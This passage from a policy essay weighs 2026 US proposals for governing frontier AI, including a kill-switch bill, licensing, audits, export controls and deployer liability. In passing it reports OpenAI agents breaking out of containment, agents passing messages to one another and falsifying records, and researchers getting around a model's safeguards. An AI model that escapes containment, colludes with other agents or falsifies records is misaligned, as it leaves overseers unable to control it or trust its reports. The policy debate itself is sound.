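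Identity checks also need to exist before an emergency. In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted foreign nationals' access to two new Anthropic models after Amazon researchers found a way around one model's safeguards. According to Roll Call, Anthropic could not reliably verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the department lifted the controls later that month. Duties on cloud companies also don't help when an agent runs on its operator's own hardware.

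In the five-firm case, an activity rule for C and an identification duty for D would do more than any of the federal proposals. A licence for open-weight releases would add something those two measures cannot, because it would apply while A can still decide whether to release the weights.

### Is Congress fixing the right problem?

Klonick thinks the kill switch bill addresses the wrong problem. OpenAI described its models as so capable and determined that they broke out, which she reads as both an apology and an advertisement. She borrows the historian Lee Vinsel's term "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts an industry's grandest claims about itself. Legislators who believe OpenAI's story will want a way to switch off an overpowering machine. In her account, the breach revealed that OpenAI had disabled its own safeguards and set up its containment badly, with no outside oversight and no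 clear liability to the victim.

She also warns that a poor choice will be hard to undo, like the cookie consent notices still found across websites. She would require incident reports, independent audits of containment, security standards for internal tests, and liability for harm to third parties. What happened in July supports much of this, since giving Washington the power to order a shutdown would not have made OpenAI's staff interpret their own warnings correctly.

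The best reply is that the models' behaviour matters as well as the company's mistakes. In *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, Schneier agrees that OpenAI turned a security failure into publicity, but argues that the implications are real and go well beyond one model or company, because agents pursue goals in ways their users neither expect nor want. Klonick was also writing on 29 July, before investigators described agents passing messages to one another and falsifying records. Better sandboxes would stop more escape attempts without reducing how often agents try.

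She criticized most existing and proposed rules for not covering internal use. That criticism is somewhat weaker now than it was in the summer because the proposals have changed. The SAFE AI Act would cover internal use and add outside testing and liability to third parties, though the draft still does not clearly cover a deployer that did not train any models.

Another objection to new legislation is that existing law may be enough. Negligence law already applies to careless operators, California has sued under statutes far older than AI, and the June controls showed that the government can take a model off the market within days. Klonick cites Alan Rozenshtein, an editor at the legal site Lawfare, who argues that export controls already work as a kill switch in practice. The executive branch is also acting without Congress. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House task force has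 told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, and they see MONITOR's licences as a formal version of what the administration already does.

This is a fair argument against the kill switch bill, which would largely duplicate a power the government has used, but it is a much weaker argument against all legislation. Rozenshtein himself sees serious due process problems in the use of export controls. Those controls govern who may have access to a technology, and they do not require anyone to secure a sandbox, keep logs or warn a victim. An administration can also drop informal demands made by it or its predecessor. Under existing law, F could still lose no matter how careless C had been.

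On the other side, a coalition that includes Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund wants binding federal standards. In a 16 September letter to Senate leaders, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), it asks for enforceable safety rules set by the government rather than the companies, compulsory independent audits, and for states to keep the right to go further. The signatories argue that voluntary transparency lets companies decide what to disclose, and that companies have not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. Some of this year's incidents took months to come to light, which supports their argument. The FRONTIER Act falls short of the coalition's demands, since Hashim and colleagues find no binding federal safety standards in it.

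Critics of this approach can reply that a rule binds only in proportion to the enforcing agency's capacity. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this point about an earlier blueprint for federal approval of models, under which CAISI would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. The Foundation for American Innovation prefers licensed private verifiers because they can change their methods faster than Congress can amend a statute. But the Institute notes that with only about five frontier laboratories, government testers might be quicker and more independent than a private verification industry that does not yet exist.

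Capacity is a much greater problem for firms like C. The government could station evaluators in five laboratories, but not in every business that runs an agent. Binding rules for deployers would have to work mostly without inspectors, for example by requiring C to keep its logs for six months and letting a court presume carelessness if it had deleted them.
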